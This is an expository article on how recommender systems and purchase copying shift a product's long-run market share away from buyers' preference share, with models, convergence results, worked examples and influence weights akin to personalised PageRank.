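# How recommender systems shift a product's market share away from what buyers' preferences would produce

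## What it means for a recommender to distort a market share

A recommender system is software that picks products for a customer from a catalogue too large to search by hand. Online shops, video services and music services all use them. Many recommenders are collaborative filters, which suggest what similar customers bought or liked. On some platforms, most consumption now comes through recommendations. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that they drive about 80 percent of viewing on Netflix, where viewing totalled nearly 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026.

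*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines a feedback loop in which people's choices supply the data that train the recommender, and its output then influences their later choices. A product that gains a few sales through a recommendation has a better sales record in the next round of training, so the system may recommend it more.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment that shows the loop on a short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep, for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues attribute the persistence to the algorithm's training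 on responses to the boosted videos, which revealed more demand for celebrity content than the system had estimated. How far a product's share of the whole market could drift in this way is a separate question, and answering it requires a fixed point of comparison.

The natural baseline for judging distortion is the market share that buyers' own preferences would produce. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) models this comparison mathematically for a shop with two products. *The Limits of Popularity-Based Recommendations, and the Role of Social Ties* (Bressan, Leucci and colleagues, 2016) models it for a market of many buyers who copy one another's past purchases across a network.

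### Two shares in one small shop

Suppose a shop sells only two coffees, A and B. Customers come back often and buy one or the other on every visit. Left to themselves, they would pick A on 60 percent of visits. That figure is A's preference share, s₀, the share of all purchases a product would get if every buyer chose only by personal preference. Because the share is based on purchases rather than people, a customer who shops ten times as often counts ten times as much.

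Now the shop installs a screen that recommends one of the two coffees at each visit. On a fraction α of purchases the customer takes whatever the screen shows, and on the rest the customer chooses by taste as before. This fraction is the reliance. (Fleder and Hosanagar write it r, and Barlacchi and colleagues call it the adoption rate.) The screen works from the sales record, and a response function g(x) sums up its rule: g(x) is the probability that the screen shows A when A's share of past sales is x. The chance that the next purchase is A is then

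(1 − α)s₀ + α g(x).

Each purchase changes x a little, which may change g(x) and therefore the odds for the next purchase. The long-run share, s∞, is the value at which A's share settles after very many purchases.

It is not obvious that the share settles at all. The relevant mathematics concerns an urn to which someone adds black or white balls one at a time, where the chance of a black ball depends on the fraction of black balls already there. Purchases of A and B fit this description exactly. As Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, explains, if that dependence is continuous the fraction converges with probability one to a fixed point, a value x at which the chance of another black ball is x itself. For the shop this means

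s∞ = (1 − α)s₀ + α g(s∞).

A market can have several fixed points, and chance in the early purchases can determine which one it reaches. A product's long-run share may therefore differ between two runs of the same market with the same buyers.

Fleder and Hosanagar's shop behaves this way. Their recommender always shows the current leader. This rule is discontinuous when a product's share is one half, so they prove convergence for it separately. With s₀ = 0.60 and α = 0.25, A's share ends at either 0.70 or 0.45. In the second case, B keeps the majority permanently, even though fewer purchases would go to it on taste alone.

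### The ratio and the difference

The distortion ratio is the long-run share divided by the preference share:

Δ = s∞ / s₀.

Bressan and colleagues define market distortion, Δ, in the same way. A value of 1 means no distortion. If A's share falls from 0.60 to 0.45, its Δ is 0.75, and B, whose share rises from 0.40 to 0.55, has a Δ of 1.375.

The ratio Δ is the better measure of what a recommender does to a given seller, while the difference, s∞ − s₀, is the better measure of how much of the market it has moved. A product that goes from 0.1 percent of the market to 0.3 percent has a Δ of 3. That matters to its maker, whose sales have tripled, but the market as a whole has barely changed. A product that goes from 50 percent to 60 percent has a Δ of only 1.2, yet a tenth of all purchases have shifted to it. Δ is also unreliable when s₀ is small. If s₀ is 0.1 percent, underestimating it by 0.05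 percentage points doubles Δ, and if nobody would choose the product unprompted, s₀ is zero and Δ is undefined.

The Δs of different products constrain one another. Multiply each product's Δ by its preference share and add up over all products with a positive preference share:

Σ s₀Δ = Σ s∞ = 1,

provided that these products make up the whole market. So the average of the Δs, weighted by preference share, is always 1. In the shop, 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 1.375 = 0.45 + 0.55 = 1. No recommender can raise every product's share, and a Δ above 1 somewhere implies a Δ below 1 somewhere else. The weights matter, because the unweighted average of 0.75 and 1.375 is more than 1.

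Distortion here concerns a product's market share, not its sales. A recommender that persuades people to buy more can reduce a product's share even as the product gains customers.

### How far reliance lets a share move

Whatever the screen does, g is a probability and lies between 0 and 1. Putting those two extremes into the equation for s∞ gives the general limit:

(1 − α)s₀ ≤ s∞ ≤ (1 − α)s₀ + α.

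The lower end is the case in which the recommender never shows the product, so that it lives on purchases made by taste. At the upper end the recommender shows nothing else. The argument uses no other fact about the recommender, so the limit covers personalised systems, bestseller lists and paid placement alike. Subtracting s₀ gives the range of the difference, from −αs₀ to α(1 − s₀). Dividing by s₀ gives the range of the ratio:

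1 − α ≤ Δ ≤ 1 − α + α/s₀.

With a reliance of 0.2, the limits for three products of different size are as follows.

| Preference share s₀ | Long-run share s∞ | Difference s∞ − s₀ | Ratio Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | −0.10 to +0.10 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.28 | −0.02 to +0.18 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.208 | −0.002 to +0.198 | 0.8 to 20.8 |

The lower limit on Δ is the same for every product. No product can lose more than a fifth of its preference share, because four fifths of purchases still follow buyers' preferences. The upper limit is much higher for small products. The recommender controls a fifth of all purchases, which is twenty times what a product with a one-percent preference share would sell without it.

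Only one product can reach its ceiling at a time, and when one does, all the others are at their floors. Suppose a hundred products have a preference share of one percent each and the recommender always shows the same one. That product has a Δ of 20.8, the other ninety-nine have 0.8, and the average is 1, as it must be. Always showing the leader could sustain this outcome, since the product has 20.8 percent of the market and each rival has only 0.8 percent. In a two-product shop, a product with 20.8 percent would be far behind, so the recommender would have to favour it for some reason other than sales.

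Real rules reach both ends of this limit, as the outcomes of 0.45 and 0.70 in Fleder and Hosanagar's example show. But the limit is a poor forecast for many recommenders. Bressan and colleagues computed Δ for buyers who copy past purchases across six real social networks, with α at 0.2, and always found it within 0.002 of 1. How far a share can move depends on reliance, and how far it moves within that range depends on the recommendation rule.

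The derivation tacitly assumes that purchases made by taste reflect the tastes of all buyers. If people who prefer coffee A follow the recommendations more often than people who prefer B, the purchases made by taste no longer split 60 to 40. The limit still holds if α is the reliance of the most reliant buyer instead of the average, but the range is wider.

It is also hard to estimate α, and counting clicks on recommendations overstates it. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, examined nine months of Amazon browsing by 2.1 million people, in which about 30 percent of product-page visits came through recommendation links. To isolate the clicks that recommendations caused, they looked for products whose direct traffic jumped suddenly while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed flat. They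 concluded that at least 75 percent of the visits made through recommendations would probably have happened anyway. Someone who has come for winter gloves, for example, may well search for a hat without prompting. If the same proportion held for all recommendation traffic, the links would have caused at most 7 or 8 percent of visits, but the estimate rests on one type of recommendation and about 4,000 products. Bressan and colleagues cite this work when they describe their own value of 0.2 as deliberately generous to the recommender.

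The 80 percent figure for Netflix needs the same caution. Treating it as α would imply that a title with a one-percent preference share could take 80 percent of all viewing, but Netflix aims its recommendations at people already inclined to watch. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, compared viewers who were recommended a title with average viewers who were not, and attributed 51.3 percent of the gap in viewing to the first group's stronger inclination to watch it anyway.

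Full reliance is no longer hypothetical, however, because customers can now hand the whole choice to an AI shopping agent. α is then 1, and the limit runs from 0 to 1, so it no longer constrains the product's share. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had several of that year's AI models choose from the same eight fitness watches. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit model 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25 percent of the time. Nobody measured the watch's preference share, but it is the same whichever AI model chooses, so the watch's Δ under Claude Sonnet 4 is about 1.8 times its Δ under the other two. The agents did not learn from earlier sales, so a feedback loop did not cause this gap.

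### Distortion and concentration

Much of the research on recommenders is about whether they concentrate sales on a few hits or spread them over many products. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few take nearly all the sales. It depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which product holds which. For two products, as Fleder and Hosanagar note, it is proportional to how far either share is from one half.

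Suppose preferences would divide the coffee market 60 to 40 between A and B, and the recommender turns this into 40 to 60. The Gini coefficient stays the same, but A has a Δ of 0.67, B has a Δ of 1.5, and the less preferred product now leads. This can happen in Fleder and Hosanagar's shop when the reliance is one third. A product can also lose share while the market becomes more equal. If A falls from 0.60 to 0.45, for example, it loses a quarter of its preference share, but the two shares are closer together. A Gini coefficient that differs from its value in the preference-only market therefore shows that some shares have moved, but shares can also move without changing it.

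Measures of concentration can also conflict. When Zielnicki and colleagues simulated a Netflix that recommended the same most popular titles to everybody, the Gini coefficient was 0.1 percent lower than under the existing system, but the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, was 42.5 percent higher. Concentration is also separate from whether buyers grow more alike. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) reports that two recommenders can make users similar to about the same degree and still produce different distributions of consumption across items.

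Recommenders do not always shift demand towards hits. Aridor and colleagues compared a frozen version of Netflix's system with one that engineers kept improving, in a 60-day experiment on 8.5 million subscribers. The improved version moved plays from the top 5 percent of titles to moderately popular ones, and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of plays fell by 1.2 percent. Both groups had a recommender, so the experiment measures the effect of improving one, not the value of Δ for any title.

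### What the benchmark holds fixed

The comparison between s₀ and s∞ assumes that tastes, the set of products and prices are the same with and without the recommender. Bressan and colleagues give each buyer a fixed set of probabilities over a fixed list of products. Fleder and Hosanagar also keep purchase probabilities and supply constant. Neither model includes prices, so any effect of price on demand is already part of the preferences. Both models suit goods that people buy repeatedly, such as coffee, better than books or films.

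Both real markets and simulations can violate any of these conditions. In the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, shoppers who ignore the recommender still draw 40 percent of the items they consider from a list of currently popular items. Their choices therefore shift with popularity, so even a run with zero reliance on the recommender does not yield a preference share in the sense of s₀.

On a working platform, s₀ also cannot be observed directly, because sales already reflect both buyers' tastes and the platform's recommendations. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate the two influences using a single snapshot of users' ratings. Zielnicki and colleagues did so for viewing by modelling a recommendation as a bonus added to a title's intrinsic appeal.

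## How copying past purchases settles at a long-run share

In the coffee shop, every customer got recommendations from the same screen. Bressan and colleagues replace the screen with a network of buyers who copy one another's past purchases, and they derive an exact formula for a product's long-run market share. That share depends only on what the buyers prefer, how often each of them buys and copies, and whom they copy.

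### The rules of the model

The market has a fixed set of buyers and a fixed list of products. Purchases happen one at a time, and the time t is simply the number of purchases so far. Each buyer u has:

- a purchase rate f_u, the probability that the next purchase in the market is u's (the rates of all buyers add up to 1);
- preferences, meaning a fixed probability for each product. The analysis follows one product and lumps its rivals together, so a single number b_u is enough, the probability that u picks this product when choosing by taste;
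- a reliance α_u, which is below 1 and can differ from buyer to buyer;
- a list of purchases from before the recommender started, with at least one item on it.

An arrow from buyer v to buyer u means that u sometimes copies v, and its weight w_vu is the fraction of u's copying that goes to v. The weights of the arrows pointing at u add up to 1. A buyer with no incoming arrows copies nobody and has a reliance of 0.

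At each step, one buyer u, drawn at random according to the rates f, makes a purchase. With probability 1 − α_u, u chooses by taste. Otherwise u picks a neighbour v at random according to the weights and copies one of v's past purchases, chosen at random. If u copies v and the product makes up 30 percent of v's purchases, u then has a 30 percent chance of buying it.

Neighbours can be friends, but arrows can also join customers with similar purchase records, which brings the model closer to a collaborative filter. If every buyer copies every other with equal weight, and all buy equally often, the draw amounts to recommending each product in proportion to its sales in the whole market. An arrow from a buyer back to the same buyer represents habit.

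### The balance equation

Suppose the market has settled, and let x_u be the product's share of u's purchases. A fraction 1 − α_u of those purchases follows u's taste, and the rest reproduces the shares in the histories that u copies. So

x_u = (1 − α_u) b_u + α_u Σ w_vu x_v,

where the sum runs over all buyers v. This is the coffee-shop equation again, with one line per buyer, and the average share among a buyer's neighbours has taken the place of the response function g. The lines depend on one another, since u's share depends on v's, which may depend on u's. Matrix notation handles them all at once:

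x = (I − A)b + AMx.

Here x and b are columns that list every buyer's share and preference. A is a table with the reliances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by A scales each buyer's entry by that buyer's reliance. I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and I − A therefore scales each entry by the fraction of purchases that the buyer makes by taste. Row u of M holds the weights w_vu, so Mx replaces each buyer's share with the average share among the people that buyer copies. Moving the terms in x to one side gives (I − AM)x = (I − A)b, and hence

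x∞ = (I − AM)⁻¹(I − A)b.

The inverse exists because every row of AM adds up to less than 1. It also has an expansion that makes the formula easier to read:

(I − AM)⁻¹ = I + AM + (AM)² + (AM)³ + …

Each term stands for one more step of copying. If every buyer has a reliance of 0.2, buyers make 80 percent of purchases by taste, 16 percent by copying a purchase someone else made by taste, and 3.2 percent through two steps of copying. Longer chains account for the remaining 0.8 percent. In the long run every chain ends with a person choosing by taste, so each buyer's long-run share is a weighted average of the preferences of everyone in the market. It cannot be higher than the strongest preference for the product among those buyers or lower than the weakest.

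The formula does not include purchases made before the recommender started, so a product that everybody owned at the outset ends up with the same share as it would have had without that head start. In Fleder and Hosanagar's shop, by contrast, chance events early on could permanently determine the outcome.

The product's total share, s∞ = Σ f_u x_u, is the average of the individual shares weighted by purchase rates. The preference share is s₀ = Σ f_u b_u. Distortion arises when copying gives some buyers' preferences an influence weight, γ, that differs from their purchase rate. If all buyers have the same reliance and copy from one pooled sales record, the two are equal. The response function is then g(x) = x, and the coffee-shop equation becomes s∞ = (1 − α)s₀ + αs∞. For α below 1, the only solution is s∞ = s₀, so copying in proportion to past sales does not by itself distort the total share.

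The same formula appears in Friedkin and Johnsen's model of opinion, in which people discuss a question but partly stick to their original views. In the notation of *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), Θ contains each person's stubbornness, W contains the weights people give one another, and the final opinions are (I − (I − Θ)W)⁻¹Θ times the initial ones. Setting every person's stubbornness to 1 − α and W to M gives x∞, so the two processes end at the same numbers. Bressan and colleagues cite the opinion model but describe it as far from their own, because their buyers act at random and draw on a whole history of purchases.

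### A market of two buyers

Suppose two buyers purchase equally often. Buyer 1 copies nobody, and buyer 2 copies buyer 1 on 20 percent of purchases. When choosing by taste, buyer 1 picks the product 90 percent of the time and buyer 2 picks it 10 percent of the time, so the preference share is 0.50.

Buyer 1's share stays at 0.9. Buyer 2's is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The total share is the average of the two, 0.58, which gives a Δ of 1.16. If the preferences are swapped, buyer 1 stays at 0.1 and buyer 2 ends at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The total share is 0.42 and Δ is 0.84.

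| Variant | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | s₀ | s∞ | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 2 copies buyer 1, preferences 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| Same, preferences 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Each copies the other at 0.2, preferences 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Buyer 2 copies buyer 1 and buys nine times as often, preferences 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.324 | 1.80 |

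When the two buyers copy each other, both change what they buy, but the changes cancel and the total stays the same. In the last variant, each buyer's own share is the same as in the first, because the formula for x∞ does not include purchase rates. Those rates matter only when the shares are added up. Buyer 2 now makes most of the purchases, so the product's gain is large relative to its small preference share.

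The example also shows why the general limit on a share must use the reliance of the most reliant buyer rather than the average over all purchases. Buyer 2 has a reliance of 0.2 and buyer 1 never copies, so when both buy equally often, a tenth of all purchases are copies. Putting 0.1 into the limit would confine the share to between 0.45 and 0.55, but the shares in the example, 0.58 and 0.42, are both outside that range. Using 0.2 gives a range of 0.40 to 0.60, which contains both.

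### Why the shares converge

The balance equation describes a settled market but does not show that the market settles. Bressan and colleagues prove that it does by tracking the error, the gap between a product's expected share in a buyer's history and that buyer's entry in x∞.

Buyer u's next purchase is the product with probability (1 − α_u)b_u plus α_u times the average share in the histories that u copies. The settled value has the same preference term, (1 − α_u)b_u, so the difference between the two is α_u times the average error in those histories. If no buyer's history is off by more than c, the probability that a new purchase is the product is off by at most αc, where α is the largest reliance in the market.

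The older purchases may still have the larger error, but they count for less and less in the draw as new ones accumulate, until every history has an error only slightly above αc. The proof uses the looser bound (1 + α)c/2. The argument then applies again with this smaller number in place of c. At a reliance of 0.2, each round cuts the bound to 60 percent of its previous value, so after ten rounds it is below 1 percent of its starting value. The argument can be repeated indefinitely, so the error goes to zero.

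The argument fails if everybody copies all the time, because αc is then no smaller than c. Kaur and Sahasrabudhe (2019), in *Interacting Urns on a Finite Directed Graph*, studied that case with a network of urns, each of which receives balls in the colours drawn from its neighbours. When every urn had the same number of neighbours and all of them only copied, the urns approached the same share of white balls, but that share was random because there was no taste to pull it towards any particular value.

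### The past has to fade

So far, every purchase in a neighbour's history has been equally likely to be drawn. The theorem also covers recommenders that weight a neighbour's purchases by when they happened, provided that the expected weight of any given purchase tends to zero over time. Bressan and colleagues call this condition "the past fading away".

A uniform draw meets the condition, since one purchase among a thousand has a weight of one thousandth. So does a recommender that uses only the last ten purchases, because each purchase drops out after ten more. Raghavan's slides on the model, *Three One results on recommendation systems*, add weights that decay exponentially with age. The long-run share x∞ is the same in all these cases because its formula does not include the memory weights. A site that recommends from this week's sales and one that recommends from its complete sales record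 therefore have the same expected long-run share, provided that both draw in proportion to the purchases they count.

The result can fail if the weight on past purchases doesn't fade. Suppose every buyer bought the same product before the recommender started, and the recommender always gives that purchase a weight of 1. It then recommends only that product, no matter what people buy afterwards. If all buyers have a reliance of 0.2 and the product's preference share is 0.10, its total share settles at 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.28. This is the highest share the general limit allows, with a Δ of 2.8, and the product reaches it only because it was bought first. In a second counterexample, the histories start with two products and the recommender periodically switches between them, so the probability that it recommends either one swings between 0 and 1 without settling.

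Both counterexamples are contrived, but they show that in this model, copying past purchases permanently favors whatever sold first only if the recommender keeps returning to the same old purchases.

### The average market and a single market

The theorem is about expected shares, which are averages over many replays of the same market with the same buyers but different chance outcomes. A real platform runs only once, and its share can be far from that average. Suppose a market starts with one sale of A and one of B, and every later purchase copies a random earlier one. A's share, averaged over replays, is always one half, but each replay settles at its own share, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

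Reliance is below 1 in the model, which rules out this case, but short memory produces another. Bressan and colleagues simulated markets on real social networks in which recommendations drew only on each buyer's last 100 purchases, with a reliance of 0.2 and an average of 10,000 purchases per buyer. The largest gap across all buyers between the product's share in the recent purchases and its predicted value fell quickly at first, then kept oscillating around 0.22.

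That number describes the buyer in the network who is furthest from the predicted value at each moment, not a typical buyer. If a product accounts for about half of someone's purchases, its share of their last 100 purchases has a standard deviation of roughly 0.05. Most buyers are within a few hundredths of the predicted value, but among tens of thousands of buyers, at least one will be more than four standard deviations away. These individual errors largely cancel in the market total.

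The oscillation never dies down because the sample stays the same size. A market with finite memory has finitely many possible states, one for each combination of recent purchases. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026) finds that a related process has a unique stationary distribution. In the long run, such a process keeps moving between states but spends a fixed fraction of its time in each, wherever it started.

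A product's market share, however, counts all its sales, not just the last hundred per buyer. When Bressan and colleagues measured the share of each buyer's purchases since the start of the run, the largest gap shrank towards zero, even though the recommendations were still fluctuating. The Friedkin–Johnsen model behaves similarly if people talk at random moments instead of all at once. *Ergodic Randomized Algorithms and Dynamics over Networks* (2013) proves that each person's opinion, averaged over time, converges to the value in the original model. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) points out that the opinions themselves keep oscillating around that value.

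Bressan and colleagues left open whether every history converges in the full model, though their simulations suggest that it does. Proofs exist for closely related models. In *Strong limit theorems for step-reinforced random walks*, Hu and Zhang (2023) study what is in effect one buyer who repeats a random earlier purchase with probability p and otherwise chooses afresh. They prove that, for any p between 0 and 1, the buyer's average converges with probability one to the value that fresh choices alone would give.

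Kaur and Sahasrabudhe prove the same kind of result for a network of urns. Some of the urns have fixed contents and influence the others, so they can represent buyers' preferences. An urn represents a buyer with a reliance of 0.2 if it is connected to four fixed urns that contain that buyer's preferences and to one other buyer's urn. The share in each urn then converges with probability one, and its limit satisfies the balance equation. This version assumes that everyone buys in every round and draws on a full history, so it does not cover unequal purchase rates or other kinds of memory. Still, it makes it likely that the formula for x∞ describes individual markets and not only their average.

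### How long it takes

For a recommender that draws uniformly from the whole history, Bressan and colleagues state a bound on the speed of convergence. After t purchases, the error in the expected shares is at most of the order of

t^(α−1),

where α is again the largest reliance in the market. They omit the proof, but the exponent is easy to recover when everyone copies from one pooled sales record. After t purchases, one more moves the recorded share by about 1/t of the difference between the new purchase and the record. The copied part of that purchase reproduces the record's error on average, and only the part made by taste corrects it. Each purchase therefore reduces the error by a fraction of about (1 − α)/t. Multiplied together, these reductions give t^(α−1). Franchini gives the same exponent for any urn whose response is a straight line.

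To make the error ten times smaller, the number of purchases has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/(1−α)), where α is the reliance. This factor is about 18 at a reliance of 0.2 and 10 billion at 0.9.

This error comes from the starting history and remains after averaging over many replays. A single market also has random error, which often shrinks more slowly. In Hu and Zhang's one-buyer model, where p corresponds to reliance, the random error after n purchases is of order n^(−1/2) when p is below one half. When p is above one half, it is of order n^(p−1), the same as the bound for the expected share.

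| Reliance | Factor for a tenfold smaller error in the expected share | Factor for a tenfold smaller random error in one history |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | slightly more than 100 |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | 10 billion |

So at a reliance of 0.2, ordinary chance is the larger obstacle. Copying increases the random error only a little, to 1.29 times what it would be if the buyer chose every item independently, according to Hu and Zhang's formula.

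At a reliance of 0.9, by contrast, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many purchases. If a product is ten percentage points above its long-run share after a thousand purchases, it will still be about five points above after a million. The theorem implies that this excess eventually disappears, but that could take longer than the shop stays in business. When reliance is above one half, the random error in a given history approaches n^(p−1) times a random number that stays fixed for that history. Luck in the early purchases therefore largely decides whether the share approaches its limit from above or below. A platform on which buyers delegate most of their choices could show a large and lasting distortion even though its long-run Δ is 1.

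The bound uses the highest reliance of any buyer, so one very reliant buyer can make it much too pessimistic for the market as a whole. In the two-buyer example, the bound is t^(−0.8), but buyer 2's error falls roughly like (log t)/t because buyer 1 copies nobody and soon becomes a reliable source. The time t also counts purchases across the whole market. With 100,000 buyers, a million purchases is only ten each on average, so individual histories are still short.

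If recommendations draw on only the last 100 purchases, the starting history drops out after 100 more, and each such turnover leaves the expected error at most about α times what it was. The effect of an accidental lead therefore fades quickly, but the recommendations never stop fluctuating, whereas a full history gives steady recommendations that take much longer to correct. Intermediate schemes are possible too. Majumdar and Maulik (2025), in *Functional limit theorems and phase transition for step reinforced random walks*, study a single walker who recalls past steps with unequal weights, and they prove a law of large numbers for the walker's average. The random deviations from it either look like Gaussian noise or follow a power law with a random multiplier that early events largely determine.

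### Conditions on the result

The model covers only repeat purchases because its balance equation holds only if the probability b_u is constant. For a novel, that probability drops once the buyer owns a copy. Bressan and colleagues leave goods that people usually buy once to future work.

Tastes also have to stay fixed. A customer who tries a coffee on a recommendation may come to prefer it, so b_u rises with exposure. The more this happens, the weaker the pull back toward a predictable share becomes. In the extreme case, where taste reflects only a person's past purchases, the market would return to pure copying, with its random outcomes.

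Buyers in the model also buy whatever is recommended. Buyer 2 would choose the product by taste one time in ten, but buys it whenever it is recommended. A buyer who rejected unappealing recommendations and chose by taste instead would end up with a share below 0.26, and the product's Δ would be closer to 1.

The most important assumption is that copying is proportional, so a product with 30 percent of a neighbour's purchases gets 30 percent of that neighbour's recommendations. This makes the balance equation linear, with a single solution. If a recommender instead shows the leading product more often than its share of purchases, the market may have several possible long-run shares.

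## How unequal influence between buyers tilts the total

In the two-buyer market, the same copying raised the product's share when buyer 1 liked the product and lowered it when buyer 1 did not. The effect depended on whose taste the copying spread. Each buyer's influence weight, γ, measures how much the copying spreads that buyer's taste.

### Influence weights

The solution for x∞ multiplies the buyers' preferences by the table L = (I − AM)⁻¹(I − A), in which L_uv is the weight that v's preference carries in u's long-run share. Averaging L_uv over every buyer u, in proportion to purchase rates, gives v's influence weight in the whole market:

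γ_v = Σ f_u L_uv.

The influence weights of all buyers add up to 1. Multiplying each buyer's preference by that buyer's influence weight and adding up gives the long-run share, s∞ = γ·b. Doing the same with purchase rates gives the preference share, s₀ = f·b. Bressan and colleagues therefore write the distortion ratio as

Δ = γ·b / f·b.

Suppose again that two buyers purchase equally often and buyer 2 copies buyer 1 on a fifth of purchases. Buyer 1's taste then accounts for all of buyer 1's purchases and a fifth of buyer 2's, so the influence weights are 0.6 and 0.4. With preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, the share is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58, as before. The weights are the same for every product in the catalogue, so they need to be calculated only once.

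If all n buyers purchase equally often, nγ expresses influence on a scale where the average is 1. A buyer with an nγ of 2 counts as much as two average buyers. The ratio becomes

Δ = Σ b_u (nγ_u) / Σ b_u,

which is the average influence of the product's own customers, each counted in proportion to how often they would choose it unprompted. In the example, nγ is 1.2 for buyer 1 and 0.8 for buyer 2, and Δ is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.16.

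The same relation has a more revealing form. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since nγ averages 1, the average of nγ times b is mean(b) + Cov(nγ, b). Dividing by mean(b) gives

Δ − 1 = Cov(nγ, b) / mean(b).

Proportional copying therefore distorts a product's total share only if influential buyers like the product more, or less, than other buyers do. Unequal influence or varied tastes alone would not distort the total.

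When purchase rates differ, γ/f replaces nγ, and the averages are over purchases instead of people. If buyer 2 buys nine times as often as buyer 1, the influence weights are 0.28 for buyer 1 and 0.72 for buyer 2. Their shares of purchases are 0.1 and 0.9, so buyer 1's influence is 2.8 times their share and buyer 2's is 0.8 times. Without the recommender, each buyer would account for half of the product's sales, so Δ is the average of 2.8 and 0.8, which is the 1.80 found earlier.

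### When copying leaves the total unchanged

The covariance is zero, and Δ is 1, in each of these cases:

- All buyers have the same taste. Copying then replaces one buyer's preference with an identical one.
- Influence is balanced, so that every buyer's γ equals that buyer's purchase rate. With equal rates and equal reliance, this happens when others copy each buyer as much as that buyer copies others. In the notation of the model, the weights on the arrows leaving each buyer add up to 1, just as the weights on the arrows coming in do.
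- Tastes and influence both vary, but they are unrelated. Influential buyers who like the product and influential buyers who dislike it then offset one another.

When influence is balanced across buyers, it doesn't tilt the total for any product, whatever people's tastes. If influence is unbalanced, it still doesn't tilt a product's total as long as taste for that product is unrelated to influence, which can be true for coffee but not for running shoes.

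Buyers can have unequal influence even when every friendship is mutual. Suppose one person has three friends who have no other friends, and all four copy on a fifth of their purchases. The three friends copy only the central person, who copies each of them equally. The central person's nγ is 1.33 and each friend's is 0.89. If only the central person would buy a certain product without copying, copying raises its share by a third.

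### One popularity list for everyone

Many shops base recommendations on a single sales record for all customers. Copying in proportion to past sales leaves a product's total market share unchanged if all buyers rely on the recommender equally, but shifts it towards the preferences of buyers who ignore the recommender if some rely on it more than others.

The reason is that a copied purchase only repeats what is already in the record. Buyer u's share is (1 − α_u)b_u + α_u s∞, and averaging over all purchases and solving for s∞ gives

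s∞ = Σ f_u(1 − α_u)b_u / Σ f_u(1 − α_u).

The product's market share equals its share among purchases that people make by taste, so a buyer's influence is proportional to the number of such purchases they make. If half the buyers follow the recommender's list on half their purchases, the other half never follow it, and all buy equally often, each buyer who never follows the list has twice the influence of one who sometimes does.

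| Buyers | Reliance | Preference | Combined influence | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half who use the list | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1/3 | 0.233 |
| Half who ignore it | 0 | 0.50 | 2/3 | 0.500 |
| Whole market | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.367 |

The product's share rises from 0.30 to 0.367, a Δ of 1.22. If the two halves swapped preferences, the share would fall to 0.233. If the first half's reliance approached 1, the share would approach 0.50, the preference of the buyers who never look at the list. These figures follow from the model, and no one has measured the effect in a shop. The experiments by Bressan and colleagues do not test it, because they gave all buyers the same nominal reliance.

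Some evidence suggests that a market-wide signal influences people more than their friends' choices do. In *Swayed by Friends or by the Crowd?*, Abbassi, Aperjis and Huberman (2011) asked online workers to choose between two hypothetical hotels, one with more stars from the public and the other with more recommendations from friends. An extra star doubled the odds of choosing a hotel, while an extra friend's recommendation raised them by 22 percent, so one star had about the same effect as three and a half recommendations. However, a whole star is a large difference on a five-point scale, and the workers were not spending their own money. How people weighed the two signals did not differ significantly by age, sex or education. This is only weak evidence that these groups rely on others' choices equally, because it concerns the balance between friends and crowd, not how often people follow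 either.

### What makes a buyer influential

The influence weight γ_v is the probability that a walk backwards through the market stops at v. The walk starts at a purchase picked at random. If the buyer chose by taste, the walk stops there. If the buyer copied somebody, it moves to that person's purchase and repeats the check.

PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, uses nearly the same walk. An imaginary surfer follows links at random and sometimes jumps to a random page, and a page's rank is the fraction of time the surfer spends there. In personalised PageRank, the surfer is more likely to jump to some pages than others. Bressan and colleagues show that γ equals personalised PageRank when everyone has the same reliance and divides their copying evenly. Each buyer links to the people they copy, and the surfer jumps to buyers in proportion to their purchase rates.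 Being copied by heavy buyers therefore gives someone more influence than being copied by occasional buyers.

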